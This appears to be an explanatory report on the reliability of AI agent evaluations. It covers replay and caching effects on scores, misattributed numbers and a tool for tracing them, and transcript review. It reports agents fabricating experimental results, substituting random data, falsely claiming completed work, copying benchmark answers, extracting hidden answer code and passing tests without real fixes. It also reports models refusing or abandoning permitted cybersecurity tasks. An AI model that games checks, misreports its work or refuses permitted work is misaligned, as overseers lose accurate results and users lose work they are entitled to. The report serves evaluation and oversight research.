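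Software products use "replay" for very different operations. NovaFabric, an open-source recorder for agents, has five replay modes. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes what each one does.

| Mode | Does it run the recorded command again? | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Forensic | No | The user can read the record without changing it |
| Semantic | No | A score for the recorded responses, based on how similar the text is |
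| Exact | No | A report on whether the record has a fixed software environment and a random seed for every call |
| Mocked | Yes | Model responses and some tool results come from the record |
| Intervention (experimental) | Yes | The command runs with a changed model response; a changed tool result appears only in the new record |

Two mode names are easy to misread. Exact mode only checks whether the record meets the conditions for an exact repeat and does not repeat anything. Semantic mode compares the wording of responses, not their meaning.

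Mocked mode is the closest to Chronicle's full replay. By default, it ends with an error if the program makes a call with no recorded response or leaves a recorded response unused. A permissive option logs these differences and continues. If the program then uses a model function that NovaFabric can't replay, the call goes to the real provider, and the replay mixes new output with recorded output. A reviewer should therefore ask for the list of differences as well as the result.

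Seyedkazemi Ardebili's paper is an unreviewed technical report with no new experiments. Its guarantees describe how the code is meant to behave, based on the author's own reading of the code.

### Caches as replay inside an evaluation

A response cache is a form of replay that happens during an evaluation, so its rules for matching requests decide what the evaluation measures.

Inspect requires the whole request to match, including the server address and the repetition number. According to the UK AI Security Institute, Inspect keeps responses for one week by default, and users can choose another period or keep them forever. The institute also reports that, until version 0.3.286, the log could show a cache with no expiry date as one that expired after a week.

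Matching by name causes trouble with aliases such as gpt-5.5. If OpenAI moves the name to a newer version, Inspect still serves the responses it stored from the old one. When the agent sends a request that isn't in the cache, perhaps because a tool returned something different, the newer version answers it. A single attempt can then contain responses from two models under one name. A dated model name prevents this too.

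According to the UK AI Security Institute's reference, the cache field in Inspect's model events is "read" when the response came from the cache, "write" when Inspect stored a new response, and empty when neither happened.

This field is separate from the count of cached input tokens. Providers store processed input to save work when the next request begins with the same text, but the model still writes a new answer. UK AISI gives an example with 13,684 tokens, of which 11,442 came from the provider's cache and 509 were output generated live.

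Other caches use different rules. NVIDIA's, for example, looks up a response by a fingerprint of the request alone. The fingerprint doesn't include a repetition number, so five identical requests all get the same response.

lmms-eval's *Response Cache* describes a more cautious rule. lmms-eval, a harness for models that handle images and video, caches a response only if the request's settings should make it deterministic. If the temperature is above zero, the request always goes to the model, so repeated attempts are all live. Inspect, by contrast, will cache sampled responses but keeps one for each repetition.

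lmms-eval's rule assumes that a temperature of zero guarantees identical responses, but hosted models can still vary at that setting. A second run will look perfectly consistent because its answers come from the cache, even if the model would have given different ones. lmms-eval also does not store empty responses. This keeps a temporary fault from being replayed in later runs, but it also means that a second run retries the problems the model left blank and not the ones it got wrong.

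An older cache that lmms-eval still documents is riskier. Within a model's folder, it looks up answers only by task name and problem ID, so a team that raises the temperature and reruns the evaluation may get the old answers back. With the newer cache, lmms-eval at least writes every response to an audit log, including those it doesn't reuse.

### One response served five times

Caching does the most damage to measures of consistency such as pass^5. Take a task that an agent solves 60% of the time. The chance that five independent live attempts all succeed is

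$$0.6^5 = 0.078$$

If the cache serves the first attempt's responses to the other four, all five succeed whenever the first one does, so the chance that all five succeed is 0.6. With 50 tasks like this, the expected number that pass all five attempts rises from about 4 to 30. Inspect's `per_epoch=False` setting lets repetitions share responses, but only if the simulated customer's messages also repeat.

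Partial reuse has a smaller effect, but it is still large:

| Separate live attempts among the five | Chance that all five succeed |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.078 |
| 4 | 0.130 |
| 3 | 0.216 |
| 2 | 0.360 |
| 1 | 0.600 |

The average success rate is no help in finding the problem, because its expected value is 60% in every row. It does become less reliable. With 250 independent attempts, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is

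$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{250}} = 0.031$$

or about 3 percentage points. With 50 separate attempts copied five times, it is about 7. A team that counts the copies as separate attempts will report less than half of the real uncertainty.

If all five attempts succeed or all five fail on almost every task in a log, the attempts may be copies. At a 60% success rate, five independent attempts all end the same way only 8.8% of the time (0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵). But the tasks may also be very easy or very hard for that agent, so the reviewer should check the cache marks before drawing a conclusion.

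### Attempts carried over from an earlier run

The log of a retried run also includes older responses. UK AISI's *Eval Suites* explains that Inspect copies in the attempts that were already complete. Other products do the same. For example, Comet's *Resume an interrupted evaluation* describes a function that returns a result for the whole experiment, including the parts that finished before the interruption. Each carried-over response is live and counts once, so the repeated-response calculation doesn't apply, but the result can still be wrong for other reasons.

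A retry can mix up problems. Inspect uses each problem's identifier to determine which ones it has already completed. If the dataset has no identifiers, Inspect numbers the problems in order. UK AISI's *Eval Sets* warns that this doesn't work if the order changes. Inspect detects shuffling done with its built-in function, but not shuffling done any other way. After an undetected shuffle, problem 7 may be a different problem in the retry, and the final log could contain one problem twice and another not at all.

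The dates can also be misleading. The UK AI Security Institute's reference lists no field that marks an attempt as carried over, so a reviewer has to compare each attempt's start time with the run's. The gap may be longer than expected, because a team can also use the same command to add repetitions to a finished set of evaluations later. If the provider updates the model in between, the log mixes two models, as in the earlier gpt-5.5 example.

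The earlier logs would help resolve this, but Inspect may have deleted them. For a set of evaluations, it makes up to ten retries by default and deletes the logs of failed runs once a task succeeds. A team that expects an audit should use the `--no-retry-cleanup` option, which keeps these logs.

Retries can also change the score itself. UK AISI's *Handling Errors* describes an option that restarts an attempt after an error, and warns that this may favour some kinds of task. Suppose that on one task an agent succeeds in 50% of attempts, gives a wrong result in 30% and crashes in 20%. If a crash counts as a failure, the success rate is 50%. If Inspect retries each crash once, the rate is

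$$0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.6$$

and the chance of five successes in a row goes up from 0.031 to 0.078. Whether that is fair depends on the cause. If the network failed, the crashes tell us nothing about the agent and the retry is reasonable. If a bug in the agent caused them, 50% is the better figure, because a real user would have met the crash. UK AISI recommends checking whether the retried attempts have significantly different results from the others.

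### How to label replayed and mixed runs

Each attempt in a log should have a label giving its source, because one log can hold new responses, cache reads and older attempts. If a single attempt has responses from several sources, each response should have its own label.

| Where the output came from | Label | What to give with it |
|---|---|---|
| A new call during this run | Live | Time, dated model name, response identifier |
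| A response cache | Cache read | Time and model version of the original call |
| An attempt that finished in an earlier run | Carried over | Identifier of the earlier log, date of the attempt |
| A new attempt after an error | Retried | The error, the number of tries, the earlier transcript if it survives |
| A recorded response in a test of other code | Replayed | The source run, which parts ran live, what counted as a match |
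| A stand-in that someone wrote for a test | Synthesised | Who or what wrote it, and why |

Replayed and synthesised outputs belong in the results for the tool or grader the team was testing, not in a table of model scores. Cache reads can count towards an average success rate if the team discloses them and counts each original response only once. For pass^5, the team should switch off the cache for both the tested model and the simulated customer. Carried-over attempts can count if the same dated version of the model produced them under the same settings.

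A short note beside the score would give most readers the information they need, for example: "We ran 250 attempts with gpt-5.5-2026-04-23, 60 on 5 October before a network failure and 190 on 6 October. No model responses came from a cache. We retried four attempts after errors, and all four failed." If a team can't say how many of its 250 attempts were separate, it shouldn't publish a pass^5 figure.

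## Fabricated and misattributed results

A team can label every output in its log correctly and still publish a number that the log doesn't support. To catch this, a reviewer has to check each published number against the files of the run that supposedly produced it. A number is fabricated if no run produced it, and misattributed if a run produced it but it is reported for the wrong run, model, metric or experiment.

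In the constructed example, the agent succeeded in 72% of its attempts and had a pass^5 of 40%. If the team's report gives pass^5 as 72%, the number is real but misattributed, because it belongs to a different metric. If the report gives 55%, which isn't in the files, the number may be fabricated. But someone may also have calculated it correctly for a subset of the tasks and never saved the result, so its absence doesn't prove fabrication.

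Most of the evidence on how often results are fabricated or misattributed comes from AI agents that run experiments and write papers about them. These agents leave behind their code, logs and result files, which readers of an ordinary paper rarely see.

### Experiments that never ran

*MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) collects 201 research tasks from machine-learning workshops. For each task, an agent has to come up with an idea, write a proposal, run experiments and write a paper. *MLR-Bench* tests six models on ideas and proposals, but it tests only one agent, Claude Code running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on the experiments, using ten hand-picked tasks. In eight of the ten, the agent reported results from synthesised or placeholder data instead of a real experiment. The paper's headline figure of 80% is therefore based only on these ten tasks and one agent from early 2025.

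The execution logs show that the agent's code would fail, often because of a runtime error or a missing software package, and the agent would make up plausible results and carry on. It did this even when instructed not to fabricate results.

Human reviewers could detect some of the invented results by reading the papers. One noticed that random sampling had scored 0.65 when it should have scored about 0.5. But the automated judge, which also had the code and logs, found more cases than the human reviewers, who mainly read the papers. Clearly written papers were not necessarily sound. When three models each produced ten complete papers, their average scores were 7.4 to 7.8 out of 10 for clarity and 3.4 to 4.1 for soundness.

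The automated judge averages ratings from Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is a weakness because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had also run the experiments. Claude rated the experiments significantly higher than Gemini did.

Chen and colleagues also looked for four kinds of error in papers from their own system and from AI Scientist V2. For both systems, faked results appeared in more than half of the ten tasks, as did methods that the code never implemented. Human annotators verified the errors that the judges had flagged, which removes false alarms, but both judges could have missed some errors, so the real numbers may be higher.

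### How stand-in data gets into a result

An agent isn't the only thing that can put invented data in a pipeline. Ordinary error-handling code can do it too:

1. A call to a model, database or website fails.
2. The code or the agent supplies a substitute of the expected type, such as random numbers, a zero or an empty table.
3. The next step accepts the substitute because the format is right.
4. The final result looks normal and shows no sign of the failure.

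In *From FAIR to AWARE*, Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues (2026) describe 28 incidents from four agent systems that their group built for the Earth sciences. After downloads failed, agents used a random-number generator to fill variables named like climate-model output. In other cases, agents published made-up climate averages with high confidence and cited real but unrelated datasets.

In one session, the data extraction failed and the system wrote a fluent answer from an empty table. In another case, a literature search kept crashing, but the system reported each crash as a search that had found no relevant documents, so it raised no alarm. Only a later review of the logs, which contained 28 identical errors, revealed the problem. The researchers chose the incidents to illustrate types of failure, so the catalogue doesn't show how common each type is.

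The group now requires a tool that can't reach its real source to return an explicit failure and name what is missing. It has banned synthetic substitutes, and a program checks the agents' code for the random-number trick and blocks it before the code runs. Kuznetsov and colleagues report that this check has caught real cases. They also recommend a delivery manifest listing what the agent requested, what it received and what the source left out, because a download marked "successful" may be incomplete.

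The same rule is useful in model evaluations. Suppose a language model grades the 250 attempts in the example, and ten of the grading calls fail. If the code records a 0 for each failed call, and all ten attempts were really successes, the success rate falls from 72% to 68%. If the code records a 1 and all ten were really failures, the rate rises to 76%. If the code instead reports each failure explicitly, the team can see that ten attempts are ungraded and grade them from the stored outputs.

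### Papers that don't match their runs

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested newer agents on problems with no known answer. Ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-up projects to their own papers. Nine agents each attempted all 15 projects, producing 135 submissions. Each submission included a paper, code and logs. The agents were Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.

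The agents received the original paper with its code and data, could use the internet, and had no time limit. If an agent stopped early, the software could relaunch it for up to five more rounds. The instructions listed all the conditions for passing, such as the rule that every number in the paper must match an entry in the logs.

None of the 135 submissions met all the conditions, and only 21 passed the integrity check. GPT-6 Astra had 11 of the 21, GPT-5.6 Sol had 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 had 4. The other six agents had none.

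The check is strict, because a single failed item fails the whole submission. But if 90% of the items were enough, the number of passing submissions would rise only from 21 to 31, and the same six agents would still have none. On average, those six met between 54% and 67% of the items.

Of the 114 submissions that failed, 90 had a mismatch between the paper and the code, 85 had numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 falsely described work as completed. Only two presented numbers typed into the program as results it had computed. A submission could have several of these problems.

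Some false claims began as mistakes in the agents' own checks. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four methods at two problem sizes, but its launch script included them at only one. It then wrote a program to check whether all the runs had finished, but took the list of runs from the launch script instead of the plan. The program therefore reported 41 out of 41 runs complete, although four planned experiments had never started. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 submissions and found that the agents had checked their own work too leniently in 58 of them.

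*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-6 Astra as the judge, which was also the agent with the most passes. Claude Opus 5.5 therefore regraded 30 of the submissions with the same instructions and criteria. It passed 12, while GPT-6 Astra had passed 6. Both judges ranked OpenAI's agents first, Anthropic's second and the open-weight models third.

Claude Opus 5.5 was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents. That fits a bias towards its own company's models, but the difference between the groups wasn't statistically significant. The two judges also ran in different software, which may partly explain why they disagreed. The 21 out of 135 is best read as one judge's count.

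### Numbers from the wrong source

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also studied why the submissions failed. The benchmark's judge had graded each of the 135 submissions four times, which gives 540 judgments, and each judgment has verdicts on many separate criteria. The researchers combined the repeats and compared the failure rates:

| Criterion | Share failed |
|---|---|
| The paper matches the code | 52% |
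| The numbers trace to recorded results | 38% |
| The paper discloses what the agent held fixed | 32% |
| The agent followed its stated method | 27% |
| Claims about what the agent ran are true | 26% |
| Baseline results are honest | 8% |
| The agent didn't report results selectively | 5% |
| No hard-coded results | 1% |

In most of the failures, the paper did not match the work behind it. In one case, an agent wrote that it had trained a model for 400 rounds, but its logs showed 320. In another, it claimed ten repetitions but had run nine.

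These verdicts don't show whether a wrong number was invented or came from the wrong place, so the researchers labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. They set aside 45 that were settings or extraction errors. Of the remaining 211, they traced 158 to the right result. Another 47 were in the files but belonged to something else, and 6 weren't in the files at all.

47 of the 53 unsupported numbers (89%) came from the wrong source. The researchers deliberately gave the sample extra numbers that an automated checker had approved. After correcting for this, they estimate the share at 81%.

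They found several recurring mistakes:

| Mistake | What the agent's paper reported | What the number was in the files |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong statistic | The error of the proposed method, 0.045 | A standard deviation from another run |
| Wrong model | The accuracy of the proposed method, 0.9992 | The accuracy of the baseline |
| Wrong average | The mean of three repetitions | The result of one repetition |
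| Wrong condition | The error of a control experiment, 0.144 | The error of a different version of the method |
| Unrelated line | An overhead factor of 1.57 | A step that took 1.57 seconds |
| Setting | An experimental result of 0.1000 | A training setting |

The last two rows point to a problem with the four-in-five estimate. The agent probably didn't copy an overhead factor from a timer, so that match may be a coincidence. An invented number could also match an unrelated line by chance and be counted as coming from the wrong source. The researchers report only a few matches with unrelated lines, and most cases do look like reporting mistakes. Still, the labels show where a number occurs in the files, which isn't always where the agent got it.

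Some of the six missing numbers came from earlier literature, and the agents seem to have calculated others while writing and not saved them, so their absence doesn't prove fabrication either.

Two of the researchers did the labelling, and they agreed on 94% of the 48 numbers that both labelled. When the first annotator relabelled 20 earlier numbers, only 75% of the labels stayed the same, and every change was towards "wrong source". The study covers only one benchmark, so the four-in-five share may not hold for other agents or kinds of work.

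### Why finding the number isn't enough

Automatically searching the files for each number in the report is almost useless against misattribution, because a misattributed number is by definition somewhere in the files. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues tried this search, it accepted 87% of the unsupported numbers in one sample and 95% in another.

Large result files also produce matches by chance. There are 1,000 possible values between 0 and 1 with three decimal places. If a run's files contain 2,000 such values, spread evenly and at random, the chance that a made-up value matches at least one of them is

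$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{1000}\right)^{2000} = 0.86$$

The real files gave a similar result. When the researchers changed the last digits of reported numbers to make them certainly wrong, 88% of the altered values still matched something.

### How to trace a number to its run

A better test also compares the words around the number in the paper with the words around it in the files. The checker that Alfaqeeh and colleagues built does this without a language model, so it gives the same verdict every time:

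1. It extracts every number with a decimal point, percent sign or exponent from the paper, along with the words nearby. For a number in a table, it uses the row label, column header and caption.
2. It searches the result files and logs for values that round to the same number. It ignores the paper's own text, the code and the agent's notes, because a number that the agent wrote there is no evidence that an experiment produced it.
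3. It scores how well the words around each match fit the words in the paper.
4. It repeats the search with ten slightly different values, called decoys, to see whether a wrong number would have scored just as well.

If *C* is the set of words around the number in the paper and *E* is the set around the match in the files, the score is

$$s = \frac{|C \cap E|}{\sqrt{|C \cup E|}\,\sqrt{|C|}}$$

The numerator counts the shared words. The denominator lowers the score of long entries that share a few words with almost everything. The checker certifies a number if its best score is at least 0.12 and no decoy scores as high.

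In a simplified version of the example, the log has an entry called "results: mean success rate" with the value 0.72. If the report says "mean success rate 72%", all three words match words in the four-word entry name, so the score is 3/(√4 × √3), or 0.87. If the report says "pass^5 72%", no words match and the score is 0, though a simple search would accept both versions.

The decoys for 72% are the even numbers from 62% to 82%, except 72%. Suppose the files also contain a second agent's mean success rate, 74%, with the same label. The decoy 74% then scores as well as the real number, so the checker doesn't certify the report's correct figure of 72%. Including the agent's name in the label would help the checker distinguish the two results.

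Of the 85 labelled numbers that the checker certified, human annotators had traced 78 to the right source, a precision of 92% (95% confidence interval 84% to 97%). The researchers fixed the thresholds before they labelled anything. On submissions held out until the end, 27 of the 29 certified numbers were right.

Most of the reduction in misattribution comes from the word comparison, which raises precision from 77% to 92%. The decoys protect against chance matches, reducing the share of deliberately wrong values that the checker certifies from 19% to 1.3%.

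The checker can certify a number from a bad experiment. For example, if the agent's code has a bug, the checker will still certify the code's output as long as the paper reports it correctly.

### "Not verified" does not mean false

To achieve this precision, the checker certifies only 23% of the numbers and misses about two thirds of those a person can trace. In the submissions held out until the end, an estimated 57% of the uncertified numbers were traceable.

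Suppose a report has 100 numbers and the checker certifies about 23 of them. At the 57% rate, about 44 of the remaining 77 have a proper source, so a reader who rejected all 77 would be wrong more often than right.

The missed numbers often have harmless causes. A sentence may report several results at once, which weakens the match with each one. Many results in a file may have similar values and labels, or a log line with a generic label may score higher than the right entry. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore recommend that a person review whatever the checker can't certify.

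A language model can help with that review. Given the same instructions and evidence as the human annotators, Claude Opus 5.5 recognised 95% of the traceable numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with 7 for the checker. Of the 52 numbers in the comparison set that both methods accepted, 51 were traceable. It makes sense to accept those numbers first and use the model's other answers only to decide what a person should review.

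The researchers also ran the checker on 99 of the submissions. It certified an average of 76% of GPT-6 Astra's numbers and 63% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8% to 17% of the numbers from each of the other agents. The comparison leaves out the submissions with the largest files and includes only four from GPT-6 Astra, so the exact percentages could change.

The benchmark's judge gave Claude Opus 5.5 high integrity scores, but the checker certified only 14% of the agent's numbers. One possible explanation is that the judge has only two or three criteria per submission for tracing numbers, so an agent could score well by getting the main results right while being careless with the rest. The researchers haven't labelled enough of this agent's numbers to test that hypothesis.

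Teams can make their reports much easier to check by giving every result a descriptive label and having software insert the numbers into the report from the result files. This prevents copying mistakes, but someone still has to check that the software takes each number from the right place.

### Choosing the best run

A correctly sourced number can still mislead if it was chosen from many runs. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe an example from InnovationEval, a study by Owen at the research group Epoch AI. Agents trained nearly identical models many times and submitted the best result for each dataset. They disclosed this only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts show that they knew what they were doing. After Owen removed the selection that broke the study's rules, little of the claimed improvement remained.

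The constructed example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the team repeats the whole evaluation ten times without changing anything and publishes only the best run. If the success rates for the tasks in the first run are the agent's true ones, the average will vary between runs with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. The best of ten runs is typically about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the team can expect to publish

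$$72 + 1.54 \times 2 \approx 75\%$$

The agent hasn't improved. Every output is live and came from the named model, and the checker could correctly certify the 75%. A reviewer can detect the selection only by learning about the other nine runs, which is a good reason for teams to register runs before they start.

A team can legitimately repeat runs and report the average and the spread, which gives a better estimate of the agent's performance than a single run. It can also use some runs to choose the best settings and then publish the result of a new run with those settings.

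### Auditors that read the whole history

A number checker can't detect whether an agent tampered with the test that produced the number, so some research systems have a second agent inspect the run's history.

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) records and audits agent runs on a benchmark of five machine-learning projects. The agent works in a folder with version control, which saves earlier states of the files, and the software logs the agent's commands, its edits and the system's output. After the run, an inspection agent checks the logs, saved versions and changed files for unauthorised changes to the grading code and suspiciously perfect results. The paper also raises concerns about agents bypassing the grading script, leaking test data into training and hard-coding scores.

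Garikaparthi and colleagues tested the inspector by planting known kinds of cheating, and they revised its instructions as they went. This shows that the inspector can learn to find those kinds, but it is weaker evidence that it can find tricks the researchers didn't think of.

Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, put deliberate errors into the claims of their research system and asked an audit agent to find them. The system saves every action and result, along with copies of the code, so the auditor can follow a claim back to the analysis behind it. The auditor scored 96.5% on F1, a measure that combines precision *P* (the share of its reports that are right) and recall *R* (the share of errors that it finds):

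$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

F1 is high only if both are high. An auditor that flagged every claim would find all the errors but have low precision.

The researchers also gave human reviewers material with planted errors. The proportion of reviewers' findings that matched a planted error was nine times as high with the audit agent as with only the paper and the code. Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, and this system saves far more of its history than most. But in a real case, the audit agent discovered that the system had accessed test data while developing a model. The team went back to an earlier saved state, closed the gap and repeated the affected work.

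Automatic reviewers in general seem to do better when they can see the run's history. Kuznetsov and colleagues cite an experiment in which a language model looked for planted problems in research methods. The model's accuracy was 55% when it had only the paper and 82% when it also had the logs and code.

### Two human cases

In September 2024, the entrepreneur Matt Shumer announced Reflection 70B, an open model for which he reported very high benchmark scores. Outside testers couldn't reproduce the scores with the model files he released. In October, Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive had supplied the training data, reported that the evaluation code had mishandled responses from an outside service, which had inflated the scores on two mathematics tests. He also released the code so that others could repeat the tests.

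By his account, this part of the dispute was a scoring error, like the failed grading calls in the earlier example. Some users also suspected that the online version of Reflection was passing their requests to another company's model. Chaudhary denied this. The benchmark scores can't settle the question, which would require statistical tests of model identity.

The Llama 4 case is closer to misattribution. In April 2025, Meta announced its Llama 4 models and gave a high score for Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The score came from an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation, not the version people could download. Meta's announcement said the score came from an experimental chat version, but LMArena said Meta should have made the customisation clearer. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons for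 people to examine. The downloadable version later ranked much lower.

The score was real, but many readers took it to be the score of the model they could download. Meta could have avoided the confusion by giving the experimental version its own name in the table and listing the downloadable version separately, with no score until LMArena had tested it.

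## What reviewers have found in stored transcripts

A published score can match its files and still mislead if the task was faulty or the agent took a shortcut. The score alone usually shows neither problem, but reviewers have found both by reading transcripts. In 2026 they also used stored transcripts to reconstruct how agents came to attack a real company's systems during an evaluation.

### Faulty tasks in τ-bench

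Kirgis and colleagues reviewed the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, the benchmark that also includes Mei Davis's shop. They had logs from 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all run with the same simple scaffold. They started with tasks that almost no agent solved and tasks that the more capable agents failed relatively often, because a faulty task could explain either pattern.

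They used these to write a rubric, a set of step-by-step instructions for deciding whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 applied it to failed attempts, using the full transcript, the airline's policy and the expected answer. The models could attribute a failure to the benchmark only if the agent had followed the policy and reasonably done what the customer asked, and they had to cite evidence from the transcript. The researchers then checked each task themselves and found errors in 25 of the 50.

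| Kind of error | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The expected answer conflicts with the policy | 9 | The agent should cancel a booking that the policy doesn't let it cancel |
| Ambiguous instructions | 8 | The customer wants to cancel a reservation, but the instructions don't specify which one |
| Database or grading error | 8 | The tool for upgrading a cabin changes only the price |

When Kirgis and colleagues excluded these tasks, the average pass^5 rose from 20.8% of 50 tasks to 40.0% of 25. The average agent solved about ten of the sound tasks in all five attempts but only 0.4 of the faulty ones, so the score rose because the faulty tasks no longer counted toward the total. Agents might score higher or lower than 40.0% on a repaired version of the full set. The AI readers checked only failed attempts, so they couldn't find faults that allowed a bad attempt to pass.

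People can disagree about which tasks are faulty. Kirgis and colleagues learned only after finishing their analysis that a group at Amazon had separately flagged 24 tasks. Twenty tasks were on both groups' lists, and 29 were on at least one. Excluding only the 20 shared tasks still raises the average pass^5 by more than half, to between 33% and 35%.

Reviewers also found differences in the transcripts of agents with similar scores. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer pushes the agent to break the airline's policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. An airline choosing between them would want to know this, but pass^5 counts giving away money the same as any other failure.

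### Refusals that counted as failures

UK AISI studied 6,390 transcripts from nine models, each of which attempted 71 cybersecurity tasks ten times. Reviewers first read a sample of failed attempts from ten tasks and noticed that some models refused to work or gave up. The reviewers then used simple counts to check how common this was.

Reviewers used transcript length to count the attempts in which the model refused to engage, which made up at least 30% of its total. The transcripts of those attempts were roughly 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in them were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". The model usually typed its refusal into the tool for submitting answers, and the grader marked each one as a wrong answer. It called that tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts, or about 85 times per attempt.

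Token counts also showed that two models from one developer used hardly any reasoning tokens, even though UK AISI had set reasoning to "high" for all the reasoning models. Anyone who knew only the settings would have assumed that these models reasoned at length.

Other models stopped working without openly refusing. They claimed the task was impossible, asked the user for help or wrote long summaries without calling any tools. To estimate how often this happened, UK AISI had a language model label messages from a subset of the tasks. UK AISI assumed the labels were accurate and acknowledged that a better study would validate them. The evidence for open refusals is stronger because it comes from transcript lengths, tool counts and repeated phrases, which anyone can check.

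Dubois and colleagues looked for refusals in another set of cybersecurity transcripts by searching for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few, but a manual check found others that it had missed because the models refused in different words. A low count from a keyword search is therefore poor evidence that refusals are rare.

### Answers that agents looked up

Transcripts can also show that a pass shouldn't count. Kirgis and colleagues describe a finding from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests agents on several benchmarks. Some agents that were supposed to research questions online instead found the benchmark's dataset on a public site, noted in their reasoning that it was a test for AI systems, and copied the answers.

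Hamin and Edelman, of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is intended to measure and how it was implemented, in a way that undermines the measurement. By this definition an agent can cheat without breaking a stated rule. In 2025 they reported what CAISI had found in its old evaluation logs:

| Benchmark | What the agents did | Share of logs, at least |
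|---|---|---|
| Cybench (security puzzles) | Found an answer or walkthrough online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | Read a later version of the code that already had the repair | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Passed the tests without properly fixing the fault | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (known security flaws) | Caused the required effect without using the specified flaw | 4.8% |

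These shares are averages over several models, and one model can account for all the cases. CAISI attributes every case in the third row to OpenAI's o4-mini, which passed five of its 498 tasks this way. That is 1% of the model's attempts, five times the average in the table, and could affect the ranking of two models a point apart.

Unsuccessful cheating was much more common. Every model that CAISI checked for this tried to guess the answer to at least one Cybench puzzle, and some did so in most of their attempts, but no guess was right. The guessing may still interest researchers studying how models behave when they are stuck, but it didn't raise any scores. For this reason, Kirgis and colleagues recommend counting how often a behaviour occurs in passed and failed attempts before deciding that it affected a score.

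According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, CAISI had run SWE-bench Verified with internet access, mainly so that agents could install software. The benchmark's documentation didn't give a clear preferred setting, so CAISI learned only from other evaluators' published transcripts that they had run it offline. CAISI now runs its coding evaluations offline.

Users of SWE-bench discovered that agents could sometimes look ahead in a project's saved history and see how programmers had later fixed the fault the agent was asked to fix. Because the leaderboard had kept public logs of earlier submissions, outsiders could go back and assess how much this had affected the results.

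### How far to trust an AI reader

CAISI had too many transcripts for people to read them all, so it used language models as readers. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes the process:

1. Three models each receive the transcript, the original score, the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples of what to flag and what to ignore.
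2. Each model reports any cheating it finds, with a confidence from 1 to 10, a reason and the numbers of the relevant messages.
3. The software combines the reports and keeps a detection if the average confidence is at least 5.

People then checked every reported case of successful cheating. Hamin and Edelman call their percentages lower bounds because the models may still have missed some cases.

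An obvious objection is that AI readers make mistakes too, so the evaluator now has two unreliable models to check. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one specific behaviour in a finished transcript is much easier than carrying out a task over thousands of steps. This is plausible, but their own results show that readers still need checking. They compared the tasks that each reader flagged with their final list of 25:

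| Reader | Tasks flagged | Flags that were right | Faulty tasks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35 | 66% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 73% | 96% |
| Amazon's group | 24 | 83% | 80% |

If Kirgis and colleagues had relied on GPT-5 alone, they would have reported that 70% of the tasks were faulty instead of 50%. The last column may also make the two models look better than they are, because the researchers checked the tasks after the models had flagged them, and the flags may have influenced their decisions. Amazon's group did not have this advantage.

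False alarms matter most when the behaviour is rare. Suppose that 3 of 1,000 transcripts contain successful cheating, about the Cybench rate. A reader that catches 95% of cheating and wrongly flags 2% of honest attempts will flag about 23 transcripts, of which 20 will be false alarms. Counting every flag as cheating would give a rate of 2.3% instead of 0.3%. But a person would still have to read only 23 transcripts instead of 1,000.

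Estimating what the reader missed is harder, because someone has to read transcripts that it didn't flag. If a person reads 100 of these at random and finds no cheating, the true rate among them could still be about 3%, since

$$0.97^{100} = 0.048$$

If 3% of transcripts contain cheating, a sample of 100 will still contain none about 5% of the time. To rule out a rate of 0.3% with the same confidence, a reviewer would have to read about 1,000 transcripts. Few teams will do that, so most reports of rare cheating can give only a minimum.

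CAISI found that some of its readers' mistakes had simple causes. The readers had trouble telling from the transcript whether an agent had succeeded, so CAISI gave them the score. They also flagged unusual but legitimate solutions, and became much more reliable once they could see the intended solution. Disagreements among the three readers helped CAISI find unclear rules. CAISI also kept the human reviewers' decisions so it could test later versions of the system against them.

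### Three results from one set of attempts

Once reviewers find cheating, they have to decide how to score it, as METR (2026) did with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of tasks it completes about half the time, based on how long those tasks take skilled humans. On METR's standard agent setup, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model METR had tested. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

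METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest result is about 24 times the lowest, although the model's outputs are the same in all three rows. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement.

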